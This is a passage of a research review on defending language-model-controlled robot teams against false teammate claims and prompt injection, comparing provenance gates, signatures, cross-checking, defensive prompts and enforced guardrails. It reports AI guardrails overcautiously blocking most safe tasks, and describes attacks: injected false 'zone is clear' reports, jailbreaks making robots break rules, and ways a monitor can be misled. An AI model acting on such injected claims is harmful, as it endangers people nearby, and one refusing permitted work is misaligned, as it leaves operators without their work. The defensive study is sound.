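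The check has to happen in the tool because showing a model evidence of authority doesn't help it tell true claims from false ones. In an earlier part of the study, messages with authenticated authority made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron act on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and their rate of acting on true claims rose by a similar amount.

A signature proves who approved a claim, but the claim can still be false. An attacker who controls a robot with its own key could sign a false report that zone B is clear, and the tool would accept it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with Llama 4 Maverick, false claims always led to a completed action when the attacker controlled enough signers and never did when it controlled too few.

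Requiring two signatures makes the attack harder but may prevent some useful work. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 requested the action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true. The protection also assumes that honest signers never sign a false claim without support for it. The robot experiments give reason to doubt this, because robots regularly repeated a teammate's report as their own. If the software signed every message a robot sent, robot 2 could add a second valid signature to robot 1's false report without going near zone B. A two-signature rule for robots would therefore need software that lets a robot sign only after its own sensors have recorded an inspection.

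## Checking claims before they are passed on: the CPV Gate

The software that delivers the message "Zone B is clear" can search the team's inspection records for evidence that someone looked, which the message alone doesn't show. Huang and colleagues built such a check for their August 2026 study and called it the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate, or CPV Gate. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what evidence supports it.

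In peer messaging and the planner-first design, the gate handles every message between robots. With the planner in the loop, it handles the robots' feedback before the planner reads it.

### One message through the gate

For each message $m$, the gate produces a decision with four parts:

$$d_m = V(m, \xi_m) = (a_m, z_m, \chi_m, e_m)$$

Here $\xi_m$ is the message's metadata, $\chi_m$ is the type of claim, $e_m$ points to any supporting evidence, $z_m$ is the verification status, and $a_m$ is what the gate does with the message.

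Suppose robot 1 writes to robot 2, "Zone B is clear, so you can take the east aisle." The gate intercepts the message and identifies it as a claim that a zone is clear. It looks for a local inspection or a verified planner record that supports the claim, and assigns the claim one of four states. Huang and colleagues don't give the exact rules for choosing a state, so the situations below are illustrations.

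| State | What the gate might find | What robot 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Robot 1 has just inspected zone B and found nobody | The message unchanged |
| Unverified | Robot 1 is repeating a visitor's remark | A warning, then the message |
| Needs a local check | Robot 1 is reporting on its own area, but has no inspection to support the report | A warning, then the message |
| Contradictory | An inspection found two people in zone B | A warning, then the message |

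The warning tells robot 2 that the claim does not prove, for example, that a zone is clear or that someone has approved a handoff. Huang and colleagues call this annotate mode, the only mode they tested. It delivers every message, even one that contradicts the evidence.

If robot 2 then tells robot 3 that zone B is clear, the gate checks that message too. The protection therefore doesn't depend on robot 2 repeating the warning, which models often drop when they rewrite a message. But the gate has to recognise the claim in its new wording.

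### Results of the six comparisons

The test used Qwen3-235B with the safety rules in every prompt, so any improvement was in addition to any effect of the rules. It covered one task for each communication design and both kinds of attacker, with three runs per condition.

| Task and design | Attacker | Violation rate, no gate | Violation rate, gate | Violated slots, no gate | Violated slots, gate |
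|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground patrol, peer messaging | Outside | 93.3% | 44.4% | 16 | 8 |
| Ground patrol, peer messaging | Inside | 100% | 55.6% | 15 | 10 |
| Air and ground patrol, planner first | Outside | 87.5% | 37.5% | 21 | 9 |
| Air and ground patrol, planner first | Inside | 66.7% | 54.2% | 16 | 13 |
| Secure handoff, planner in the loop | Outside | 33.3% | 11.1% | 6 | 2 |
| Secure handoff, planner in the loop | Inside | 38.9% | 16.7% | 7 | 3 |
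| Average rate, total slots | | 70.0% | 36.6% | 81 | 45 |

In the main experiment, adding safety rules to the prompt barely helped Qwen3's team on ground patrol against an outside attacker, but the gate halved the number of violated slots.

The violation rate fell in all six comparisons. If the gate had no effect and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, all six would show a fall once in 64 tries. The gate therefore probably helps, but three runs per condition are too few to show by how much.

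The weakest comparison, with the inside attacker on the planner-first patrol, is not good evidence that the gate helps. Violated slots fell from 5.3 per run to 4.3 with the gate, but the same kind of team averaged only 3.6 without it in the main experiment. The two sets of runs without the gate differed by more than the gate's apparent effect.

### Why robots mentioned the claim more and acted on it less

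Huang and colleagues also measured how often the attacker's claim reappeared downstream. With the gate, the claim reappeared more often in three of the four patrol comparisons and equally often in the fourth, although violations fell in all four. In both handoff comparisons, the claim reappeared slightly less often with the gate.

The paper explains that a robot can repeat a claim along with its status. For example, robot 2 might write, "Robot 1 reports that zone B is clear, but nobody has verified this." The sentence mentions the claim but doesn't give robot 3 a good reason to enter the zone.

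The largest increase came in ground patrol with the inside attacker, where the measure rose from 0% to 38.9% while the violation rate fell from 100% to 55.6%. Without the gate, the robots apparently left their zones without restating the claim. A monitor that only counted repetitions of a false claim would have rated the team without the gate as safer, even though its violation rate was higher.

### Why the states differ between attackers

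On the two patrol tasks, the gate marked most messages in the outside attacks as unverified (101 of 131 on ground patrol and 115 of 135 on air and ground patrol). In the inside attacks, it marked most as needing a local check (84 of 97 and 105 of 144, respectively).

An outside attacker's claim enters the team through a robot that has no evidence for it, so Huang and colleagues conclude that preserving the claim's origin matters most. An inside attacker's message comes from a real member of the team, so its origin looks normal, and the remaining check is whether local evidence supports the message.

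The mix of labels was different in the handoff task. Against the outside attacker, the gate marked 28 messages as unverified and 12 as contradictory. The contradictions probably appeared because this task has item and approval records that a false report can conflict with. Against the inside attacker, the gate marked all 63 messages as unverified. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that a planner should link each piece of feedback to verified evidence about the item, the carrier and the approval.

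Across all six conditions, the gate marked 92 of 610 messages as verified and only 18 as contradictory. It therefore worked mainly by pointing out missing evidence rather than by finding evidence that a claim was false. The paper doesn't report how many of the 92 verified messages contained false claims.

### The check and the warning

These totals also mean that 85% of the messages carried a warning. So many warnings might make robots more cautious about everything, whether or not the gate judges claims correctly. A fair comparison would attach the same warning to every message, or add one sentence to the prompt telling robots to treat teammates' claims as unverified. Huang and colleagues tested neither, so their results don't show how much the search for evidence contributed.

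Like a safety prompt, the warning only works if the model follows it. This may help explain why 45 violations remained, but the results don't separate violations that followed a warning from those that followed a message marked as verified. The warning has an advantage over a general rule because it arrives with the claim it applies to.

A blocking mode would take the decision away from the model. But a gate that delivered only verified messages would have withheld 518 of the 610 messages in this test. Normal work would presumably involve fewer unsupported claims. Huang and colleagues report no runs of the gate without an attacker, so how many fewer is unknown.

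For the same reason, it is unknown how much the gate would disrupt a team's work by doubting true reports. Liu and colleagues argue that a test of a defence should also report lost task performance, false stops and delay. With the gate, a robot might waste time re-checking true reports. It might also ignore a true report that people have entered zone B because nobody has verified it yet. A builder could require evidence only for claims that permit an action and let robots act on any claim that makes them more careful. That would protect the people in the zone, but an attacker could then stop the team's work with false reports of danger.

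Huang and colleagues didn't test the gate on the hospital or escort tasks, where robots often can't check an approval or the route for themselves. The gate might mark nearly every important claim in these tasks as unverified, including the true ones.

### Judging the claim and not the sender

Both attacks that Huang and colleagues tested arrive through a genuine member of the team, so the simpler defence of identifying trustworthy senders and believing their reports would not stop them.

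*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) describes hardware experiments with robot swarms in which each robot checked senders by using physical signals to estimate whether an incoming link was compromised. For example, properties of the wireless signal can reveal one attacker posing as several robots. An entry robot repeating a visitor's claim would pass this check, because its link is not compromised.

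Huang and colleagues propose that each claim should specify its role, source, evidence, authorisation, scope and freshness. For robot 1's message about zone B, the record might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Observation | Treating a report as an approval |
| Source | Robot 1's own camera | Mistaking a visitor's remark for a robot's observation |
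| Evidence | Inspection 212 | Accepting a check that never happened |
| Authorisation | None | Entering because the zone is empty, when entry also needs permission |
| Scope | East half of zone B | Driving into the unchecked west half |
| Freshness | Checked at 14:02, valid for two minutes | Relying on the report after people return |

The gate they tested covers only part of this list. It identifies the type of claim and looks for evidence, but the paper doesn't describe it setting an expiry time or limiting a claim to part of a zone. Liu and colleagues propose a similar record that also limits what each source may influence. A teammate's report could then inform a robot's route but couldn't change the shared map until someone confirmed it.

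No 2026 experiment appears to have tested the full set of fields in a robot team. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) reports the closest test, in which claims passed through chains of five software agents, each of which rewrote the claim for the next. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset and had too little evidence to confirm or refute them. In one version the agents exchanged plain text, and in the other they also passed on the claim's support status, source, evidence and history.

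When all five agents used the same model, 62.7% of the final plain-text outputs kept the original meaning, compared with 97.0% of those with a structured record. Unsupported additions fell from an average of 31% of each output to 2%. With plain text, a chain of five different models preserved the meaning of only 31.3% of claims.

This is good evidence that structure keeps a claim from changing as agents pass it along. But Cao and Dou didn't verify or block claims, and they didn't test whether a recipient would act more safely. A false report that zone B is clear would also reach the last robot intact. The structure would help only if that robot noticed the report's "unsupported" status.

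The agents also made mistakes when copying the record. Depending on the stage, they reproduced every field correctly in 84% to 94% of outputs. If the errors were independent, only about 60% of claims would have a correct record at all five stages. This supports Hu's advice to have software carry such records.

The evidence field also needs protection, because a compromised robot could invent an inspection. *PCM* proposes a separate log for software agents, in a design where no agent holds a signing key, and such a log would help here. Such protections are not yet standard. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agent systems record evidence, found that many record sources or tool calls, but few also record the support for individual claims and trace claims across agents.

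### Confirmation by other robots

Even a protected inspection record is only as reliable as the robot's sensors. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend research on quorums, in which a team accepts a claim only after enough robots have confirmed it with their own sensors. They also recommend assuming that some robots may lie. If at most $f$ robots lie, at least one of $f + 1$ matching first-hand reports comes from an honest robot, although that robot could still be mistaken.

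The reports have to be independent, because a robot that only repeats robot 1's report adds no new observation. For software agents, *When Truth Is Distributed* likewise recommends separating first-hand evidence from relayed reports and not relying on agreement alone.

*Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of cross-checking in simulated robot teams that didn't use language models. Each robot reported its position, the direction it was facing and the objects it detected. If robot 1 reported a box that robot 2 should have been able to see, robot 2's report counted as evidence for or against the box being there. A trained neural network turned these agreements and conflicts into an evidence score $s$ between 0 and 1 for each robot and each object.

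The system then accumulated the scores over time:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{t-1} + s_t, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + (1 - s_t), \qquad \text{trust} = \frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_t + \beta_t}$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at 1, so trust starts at 0.5. If a reported box scores 0.2 three times in a row, $\alpha$ becomes 1.6, $\beta$ becomes 3.4, and trust falls to 0.32. The system accepts objects with a trust of at least 0.5, so it rejects the box.

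In a simulated warehouse with five robots, two of them lying, 97.3% of the objects that the system accepted were real. Without any checking, the figure was 71.4%. But with checking, the system accepted only 85.0% of the real objects, partly because shelves often blocked the robots' views and left few chances to cross-check.

Another of their tests supports judging claims separately from senders. When the lying robots were cautious, the system could hardly identify them. Of the robots it trusted, 86.5% were honest, compared with 85.1% if it had trusted every robot. Yet 97.0% of the objects it accepted were real, compared with 88.3% without checking.

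The method is much less useful when only one robot can see the place in question. In Wang and colleagues' formulas, an object that no other robot can check keeps its starting trust of 0.5, which is just enough for acceptance if the system also trusts the reporting robot. This would apply to a report about zone B from the only robot nearby. A stricter threshold would reject that report, but it would also reject true reports that no other robot could confirm. Cross-checking also can't confirm an approval.

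A team can send another robot to look, but a patrol robot may have to leave its assigned zone to do so. Sending a scout out of an escort formation raises the same problem.

*Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* comes closest to testing physical confirmation in a team run by a language model. In its warehouse fleet, software kept a reported obstacle off the trusted map until a robot had checked the location, and the model that assigned the inspections never read the original message. Except in the three-robot case mentioned earlier, this avoided 60% to 100% of the extra travel that acting on the unchecked report would have caused. But every reported obstacle was false, so the results don't show what happens when a team waits to check a true report.

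Language models may also be inconsistent about when to check. In a simulated survey in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), robots run by a language model re-measured 72% of a teammate's readings, compared with 35% for scripted robots. But the amount of checking by the language model robots was unpredictable, and each check used part of a limited budget.

A moving robot also can't wait for a large model to assess every message. Liu and colleagues suggest running fast geometric checks on every action and saving the slower assessment of meaning for cases where something looks uncertain or abnormal. That would work well for a robot about to hit a shelf, but a false report that zone B is clear may not look abnormal. A builder would therefore also have to require the slower check for any claim that would permit an otherwise forbidden action.

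## Single robots: defensive prompts compared with rules enforced by separate software

Builders can use a prompt to state the rules of a model's task and to warn it about attackers. The main alternative is separate software that checks each action and blocks unsafe ones. Most experiments on these two approaches use a single robot, so they don't test false reports from teammates, but they measure each approach more directly than the team experiments do.

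### A warning in the prompt

In *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o steered a simulated robot around obstacles to a red can. At each step the model received a camera image, a distance map from a laser scanner (LiDAR), and a human instruction, which the attacker could write. Some of the attacker's instructions were plainly harmful, and others sounded reasonable but conflicted with the task.

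The defence consisted of a sentence warning the model that the instruction might come from an attacker and telling it to put its task first, plus an answer format that made the model state whether each input was an attack. The comparison was with the same robot without this defence. A follow-up, *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), gives the averages:

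| | Plainly harmful, no defence | Plainly harmful, defence | Conflicting with task, no defence | Conflicting with task, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 25% | 30% | 0% | 32% |
| Mission score | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Response time | 5.6 s | 6.6 s | 5.6 s | 7.1 s |

The mission score is 1 if the robot reaches the can, with partial credit for exploring without reaching it. Without an attack, the score was 0.50. The defensive prompt restored this normal performance under plainly harmful instructions, which is the best evidence in its favour. The model detected only 30% of those instructions, so the reminder may have kept it on its task even when it didn't recognise an attack. The prompt was much less effective against instructions that sounded reasonable.

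The 2024 paper summarises these results as a 30.8% improvement. This figure is the average of a 37.1% relative improvement in detection and a 24.4% improvement in performance, not the share of attacks that the defence stopped. The performance measure includes penalties for slower responses and longer texts. The detection figure is doubtful because the published averages suggest that Zhang and colleagues counted a rise from 0 to 0.32 as a 32% improvement, but a relative improvement from zero is undefined.

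The follow-up's simulation results largely repeat those of two 2024 papers, so they are not independent confirmation. The follow-up also describes an unprotected robot that lacks the warning, a memory of earlier steps, and a software check for collisions. If that description applies to these runs, the prompt did not produce the whole improvement.

The follow-up adds a physical robot, which had to reach a recycling bin among foam blocks. The defence raised its mission score from 0.36 to 0.50 under plainly harmful instructions and from 0.25 to 0.32 under the other instructions. These trials used one fixed layout, and all the main results come from GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence about current models. The more recent tests with printed notes, in which a warning usually worked, are better evidence of what a prompt can do.

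### Adding a distance check

The other 2024 paper, *SafeEmbodAI* (Zhang, Braunl and colleagues, 2024), combined the warning with a memory of the previous step and a check that the model could not override. Before the robot moved a distance $d$, software tested whether

$$l(\theta) - |d| \geq s \quad \text{for every } \theta \in [-r, r]$$

Here $l(\theta)$ is the measured distance to the nearest obstacle at angle $\theta$ from the robot's heading, $r$ is how far to each side the software checks, and $s$ is the safety margin. If the nearest obstacle is 1.5 metres away and the margin is 0.3 metres, the robot may move 1 metre but not 1.3 metres. After a failed check, the model could try again up to three times before the software ended the mission.

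In a room with fixed and moving obstacles, this combination raised the mission score under attack from 0.12 to 0.44, which the paper reports as a 267% improvement. It also raised the score without an attack from 0.30 to 0.64, so much of the benefit probably came from better navigation. The experiment did not test the three parts separately.

### How RoboSafe turns a hazard into a check

Researchers have used prompts to make robots run by language models, including commercial robots, break their rules. A distance check still works when that happens, but it guards only against collisions. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail, also called RoboSafe, that checks for many more hazards. A guardrail is software that inspects a robot's inputs, plans or actions and can intervene. RoboSafe uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a separate model, GPT-4o, plans the robot's actions.

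Suppose the robot is about to turn on a microwave with a metal fork inside. RoboSafe handles the action in four steps:

1. The guardrail's model lists the visible objects, including their condition and material, and software adds the robot's own state.
2. The software retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of earlier actions. The memory starts with eight examples and grows as the robot works.
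3. Using these cases as a guide, the model works out whether the action is dangerous and writes the danger as a condition in code. Here, the condition would be that the robot is turning on a microwave that contains metal.
4. A Python interpreter evaluates the condition. If it is true, the software blocks the action.

This happens before every action. RoboSafe also looks for hazards that depend on the order of actions. At the start of a task, its model reads the instruction and writes rules about timing, such as turning off a stove within two steps of turning it on. Software checks the robot's recent actions against these rules. If the robot breaks one, RoboSafe inserts the missing action, and the robot then returns to its original plan.

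A language model therefore still determines what counts as a hazard. The interpreter ensures only that the software applies the condition exactly as the model wrote it.

### RoboSafe compared with a prompt

The paper tested RoboSafe on household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator, using three different planning methods. One of the alternatives was Poex, a defence that adds safety rules and plan-checking steps to the planner's prompt. Averaged over the three planning methods, the results were:

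| | No defence | Poex | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous instructions carried out | 84.1% | 74.9% | 4.8% |
| Long tasks with a safe plan | 10.0% | 9.3% | 36.7% |
| Safe tasks completed | 96.2% | 39.1% | 89.0% |

The prompt stopped few hazards and blocked many safe tasks. With two of the planning methods, it cut the share of safe tasks completed from at least 95% to 21% and 27%. RoboSafe stopped far more hazards and blocked far fewer safe tasks, but it still left nearly two thirds of the long tasks without a safe plan.

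Poex's weak result is surprising because GPT-4o refused almost every open request to break the rules in the main robot-team experiment. The results may differ because the robot-team prompts named a few forbidden actions, such as leaving a zone, whereas a household robot has to recognise hazards that nobody listed. So the Poex result doesn't show that every safety prompt is this ineffective.

### RoboGuard's temporal logic rules

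An earlier guardrail, RoboGuard, checks the whole plan before the robot starts. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three general rules: respect privacy, avoid harming people and avoid hazardous areas. A model that never reads the user's messages applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes the resulting constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. Other software then checks the plan against these constraints and replaces it if it breaks any of them.

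Without RoboGuard, the GPT-4o planner accepted only 1.3% of openly harmful requests, but it produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials under the strongest attack. RoboGuard reduced the rate of unsafe plans to 2.3% and still allowed every safe task. When the attacker could see the guardrail's internal state and adapt to it, the rate was 5.2%. In tests with a physical robot, RoboGuard stopped all the attacks.

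Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints. The proof doesn't cover whether the model wrote the right constraints, and most of the remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable ones.

### The October 2026 comparison

Each guardrail's designers tested it in their own setting. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six of them on the same simulated household robot, with 300 unsafe instructions, five kinds of attack and 300 safe instructions. The results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner were:

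| Guardrail | How it decides | Attacks it never stopped | Attacks ending in harm | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 41.9% | |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Trained classifier | 40.3% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | Trained classifier | 32.1% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| MADRA | Debate between models | 47.9% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 79.9% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboGuard | Temporal logic | 92.7% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
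| RoboSafe | Code written for each action | 22.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

(The figures for the two classifiers are for versions that read only text and check the instruction before planning begins.)

RoboSafe prevented the most harm but blocked three quarters of the safe instructions. With GPT-4o as the planner, harm fell to 5.8%. RoboSafe intervened in 92.8% of the attacks but also blocked 91.0% of the safe instructions, so in this test it hardly distinguished between dangerous and harmless instructions. The robot finished only 11.3% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail.

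This contradicts RoboSafe's own paper, in which robots with the guardrail completed 89.0% of safe tasks. Both studies took their tasks from a benchmark called SafeAgentBench, but their set-ups clearly differed, because robots without a guardrail completed 96.2% of safe tasks in one study and 64.8% in the other. Until someone explains the difference, builders should measure RoboSafe's false alarms on the robot they plan to use before relying on it.

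The two studies also disagree about delay. RoboSafe's paper reports 0.15 seconds with the guardrail and 0.13 without it, but this probably leaves out the time its model needs to write the check. Wang and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the planner, measured 22.8 seconds of processing per safe task for RoboSafe. RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds, the classifiers took less than one second, and AgentSpec took almost no time.

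RoboGuard let 92.7% of attacks through without intervening, yet the share of attacks ending in harm fell from 41.9% to 23.7%. The paper attributes the drop to RoboGuard's replanning, but replanning would normally count as an intervention, which makes these results harder to interpret.

AgentSpec was fast and seldom blocked safe work, but its fixed rules missed most attacks. This matters less for a robot team whose builder can list the forbidden actions in advance. Listing them is easier for a patrol robot, which needs a rule about one boundary, than for a household robot, which could cause harm with almost any object in the kitchen.

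### Enforced rules in a robot team

Huang's group mentions RoboSafe and RoboGuard among existing safeguards, but tested neither in its experiments with robot teams. The closest test of enforced rules in a robot team is in *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026). In one task, a drone had to find a person and a rover had to drive to the place the drone reported. In the other, a humanoid robot had to load an object onto a four-legged robot before that robot could leave. One central model, GPT-5.4-mini, planned for both robots in each task.

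The experiment gave the planner identical rules in two conditions. In the first, the rules were only in the prompt. In the second, separate software also checked every command just before sending it to a robot. The table shows invalid commands as a share of all steps, over 20 scenarios per team:

| | Drone and rover | Humanoid and four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 23% | 26% |
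| Same prompt, rules enforced | 0% | 0% |

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues ran the same plans for the second team with and without enforcement, so chance differences between plans don't explain the result. Enforcement reduced the invalid commands from 9 of 35 to none. The software also blocked no valid commands in the scenarios without faults.

The drone and rover executed their commands in a simulator. Without enforcement, the planner's software sent an invalid command in each of the eight scenarios with a deliberate fault, and six of these commands moved a robot. One rover kept driving towards a destination outside the permitted area until time ran out. The second team obtained its main results with software stand-ins for the robots, then ran two demonstrations on real ones.

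The comparison favours enforcement less than the zeros suggest. For the drone and rover, six of the eight faults involved facts that the software checked only when about to send the command, such as whether a robot was available. The planner could not have known some of these facts when it wrote the plan, so the experiment measures the value of a later check as well as the weakness of a prompt. It also had no attacker, and the robots did not exchange messages in plain language.

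Even so, one of the faults resembles an unsafe claim. When the drone's report of the person's position was corrupted, the planner could infer an approximate position from the surrounding text and send the rover there. The enforcing software prevented this by reading the position from a separate record of the mission state and refusing to send the rover when that record had no usable coordinates. A false position with usable coordinates inside the permitted area would presumably have passed.

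### Where the check gets its facts

An enforced check, like the camera lock suggested for the hospital task, applies even if the planning model treats an unsafe claim as true, but that claim can still supply the check with false information.

In a hypothetical example, software lets robot 2 enter zone B only when the team's shared map marks the zone as clear, and another program updates that map from the robots' messages. If robot 1 wrongly reports that the repair crew has left the zone, the program marks it as clear. The software then lets robot 2 drive in, and the log records the action as approved.

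If the rule had been to stay west of a fixed line, with robot 2's position coming from its own sensors, robot 1's message would have made no difference. The same reasoning applies to the other tasks:

| Rule | Fact the check needs | Source that a teammate's message can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the assigned zone | The robot's position | Its own position sensors and a locked map |
| Let only the carrier handle cargo | Which robot is the carrier | A setting that only the operator can edit |
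| Stay in formation | The positions of the other robots | A separate tracking system |
| Enter a zone only when it is clear | Whether people are there | A recent inspection or fixed sensors |
| Transfer an item only with approval | Whether someone approved it | A signed record |

The first two rules are easy to enforce because the facts they depend on are local or seldom change. The other rules need equipment or records that a simple robot team may not have.

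In a test on a physical robot, RoboGuard's protection depended on the map. When an attacker told the robot to find and hit a person, RoboGuard at first allowed it to explore because the map showed nobody. Once the robot's sensors had added a person, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that stopped the collision. That was sensible, but RoboGuard would have left the constraint out if the map had wrongly shown an empty room. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly compromised one would cause safety failures.

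A robot's own sensors are not completely reliable either. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in physical AI systems, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that false satellite or laser signals can corrupt a robot's estimate of its position or hide obstacles without high-level checks detecting the problem. The attackers in Huang's experiments could only send messages, so facts from sensors would still have greatly improved the defense against them.

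Another approach is to restrict which sources can change which facts. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes software that labels every piece of information with its origin, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, text captured by a camera, or the model itself. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor may change its destination or give it permission to record. The operator signs the original mission, and the software compares every action with it. A second, independent check tests whether the action is physically safe.

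In 240 preliminary trials, attackers persuaded Claude Haiku 4.5 or the small model Qwen2.5 7B to depart from the mission 109 times, and the software rejected all 109 resulting actions. These trials tested the models' proposed actions, and tests with a full robot simulator are still to come.

To use this design for a team, a builder would have to add a label for teammates' messages, which none of the eight existing labels cover, and decide which facts those messages may change. The labels record only where information came from, not whether it is true. If a sign correctly shows that a delivery room has closed, the robot still can't choose another room until an operator signs a new mission.
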